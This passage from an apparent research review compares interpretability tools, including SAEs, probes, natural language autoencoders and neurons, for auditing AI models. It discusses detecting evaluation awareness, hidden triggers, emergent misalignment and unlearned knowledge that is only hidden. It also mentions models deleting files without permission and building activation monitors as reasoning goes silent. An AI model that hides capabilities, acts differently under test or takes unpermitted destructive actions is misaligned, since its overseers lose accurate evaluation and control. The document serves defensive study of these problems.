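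*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the team's wider change of direction, from trying to reverse-engineer models as fully as possible to working directly on problems that matter for safe AI and judging progress by empirical results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalls in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it spent most of 2024 investigating SAEs. He also describes research on evaluation awareness in which attempts at near-complete understanding were useless, but subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another worked.

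Anthropic's practice offers some support for this view. Its Sonnet 4.5 audit used ten SAE features and four contrast directions to steer the model away from evaluation awareness. For Mythos Preview, it used three contrast directions. It also tested how SAE features, emotions and personas affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Only positive emotions, negative emotions, and personas linked to careful thinking had reliable effects, and the researchers had derived the emotion and persona directions by contrasting activations, without an SAE. Trait-space monitoring, which detected harmful fine-tuning better than a small SAE did, also used such directions.

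### What a probe cannot look for

Defenders of SAEs can accept all of these results because the tests start with a known target. Training a probe for deception requires labelled examples of deception, and computing a contrast direction requires someone to think of the contrast. An SAE requires neither, so a researcher can sort its features by how much they have changed and look at the ones that changed most, which may include something nobody suspected.

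The audit of Sonnet 4.5 shows that sparse autoencoders can help find unexpected differences in a leading model, although the model's answers also gave evidence of them. The copyright feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS was more surprising. Evaluators can also find unexpected differences by having a language model compare two models' answers, but only if the differences affect what the models write.

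SAEs and ordinary probes can also be used in sequence. Der and colleagues describe finding an important feature in a worrying transcript and then using it as a probe on other transcripts. An evaluator could then collect examples of whatever the feature revealed and train an ordinary probe on them. The evaluator would need the SAE only once, to find the danger, and could use the more accurate ordinary probe for routine monitoring.

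This division of labour weakens the case for transferring whole dictionaries between models. Once an evaluator has examples of a known danger, training a new probe or finding a new contrast direction for each model takes little work.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other methods can now search for the unexpected too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

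$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's text from drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

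An NLA helped the researchers explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers also gave NLAs to automated auditors investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. These auditors found the cause of the misalignment more effectively than auditors with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

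The main weakness of these descriptions is that they can contain invented details. For example, a description may name a king who does not appear in the text, although it is usually right that the text concerns his dynasty. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. An SAE, by contrast, cannot make up a new feature, but it may lack one for the concept that matters, as with the grader in the Mythos Preview transcript.

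An NLA is trained on one model's activations, so an evaluator cannot simply move it to an unrelated model. But its output is easier to compare across models than a list of features, because the descriptions are always in English. An evaluator could run the same text through two models and compare the two verbalizers' descriptions without matching any directions. Some of the differences would come from the verbalizers. Training two verbalizers on the same model would show how many, just as training two SAEs on one model shows how much their features vary.

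Comparisons over time look easier. Anthropic made its verbalizer for Mythos Preview from an earlier version of the model, and reports that certain test scenarios produced high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness in several versions. The verbalizer's descriptions also distinguished tests from ordinary work. They indicated evaluation awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3 percent) from the company's own coding sessions, while 7.6 percent of turns in its behavioural tests showed some awareness, mostly unspoken.

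### Returning to individual neurons

The model's own neurons are another alternative, and they need no additional training. Like an SAE feature, a neuron has a strength on each token and a fixed direction that it adds to the activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They selected neurons by reading the passages that activate them and examining what the neurons add to the model's output.

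In open models, the selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. The same objection therefore applies to them as to SAEs when labels are available, although they take far fewer resources to obtain.

The older objection to neurons was that each one mixes unrelated meanings. A companion study by the same researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts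 at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, which removes another reason for preferring SAEs.

Neurons have an advantage for tracking a model through fine-tuning because each one keeps its layer and index. An evaluator can compare neuron 2,760 in layer 28 directly before and after, without refitting a dictionary and introducing the false drift that refitting causes. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to compare fine-tuned models with their base versions, including models with hidden triggers and emergent misalignment. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, which is similar to what Galichin and colleagues found with SAE features.

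They also examined models that developers had trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters for early detection because a model with hidden knowledge would score low on a behavioural test and appear to have lost the capability. This is one of the few results from examining a model's internals that concern a hazardous capability rather than a topic or a tendency.

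The advantage disappears when the models come from separate training runs, because researchers would then have to match neurons by what they do. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, might help because it translates a model's internal directions into words from its vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that still needs only one matrix per layer. Two neurons that the lens translates into the same words would be candidates for a match, but an evaluator would also have to check that they activate in the same situations.

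### Choosing between the tools

The table compares what an evaluator needs to use each tool and what the evaluator can do with the results. The cost entries are rough rankings because no study has measured all the tools on the same models.

| Tool | Labelled examples | Access | Cost for a new model | Finding the unexpected | Use on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | None for training; features need labels | Activations | High | Yes, if it learned the feature | Works on close versions; otherwise needs a map or retraining |
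| Crosscoder | None for training; features need labels | Activations of both models | High, for each pair | Yes, but it misses some differences | Describes two models at once; needs retraining for a third |
| Probe | Many for each property | Activations | Low | No | Retrain on the same examples, or use a map |
| Contrast direction | A pair of prompts or a small set | Activations | Very low | No | Recompute from the same prompts |
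| NLA | None, but needs written summaries to start | Weights and activations | High | Yes, with some invented details | Needs retraining; descriptions are comparable |
| Neurons | None; neurons need descriptions | Weights and activations | Low | Yes, in fine-tuned versions | Direct for versions of one model only |
| Comparing answers | None | Answers only | Low | Yes, if it affects the answers | Works on any two models |

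The tools that need the fewest resources are also the easiest to use on a new model, because an evaluator can store the prompts or examples and repeat the procedure. SAEs and NLAs take the most resources to set up but can reveal things nobody has thought to look for. When the new model is a fine-tuned version of a known one, an evaluator can also use neurons for open-ended search with few resources.

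Anthropic's recent plans make all internal methods more important but do not favour SAEs. Lindsey explains that a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking silently. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. SAEs, probes, neurons and verbalizers can all be used to build such monitors.

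Evaluators outside the company may have to choose a tool based on their access to the model before they consider cost or accuracy. Every tool in the table except comparing answers requires the model's activations, and two also require its weights. Developers of closed models rarely give these to outsiders. Independent evaluators can use any of the tools on an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but for Claude or GPT they would have to compare the models' answers or rely on the developer to run the other tools.
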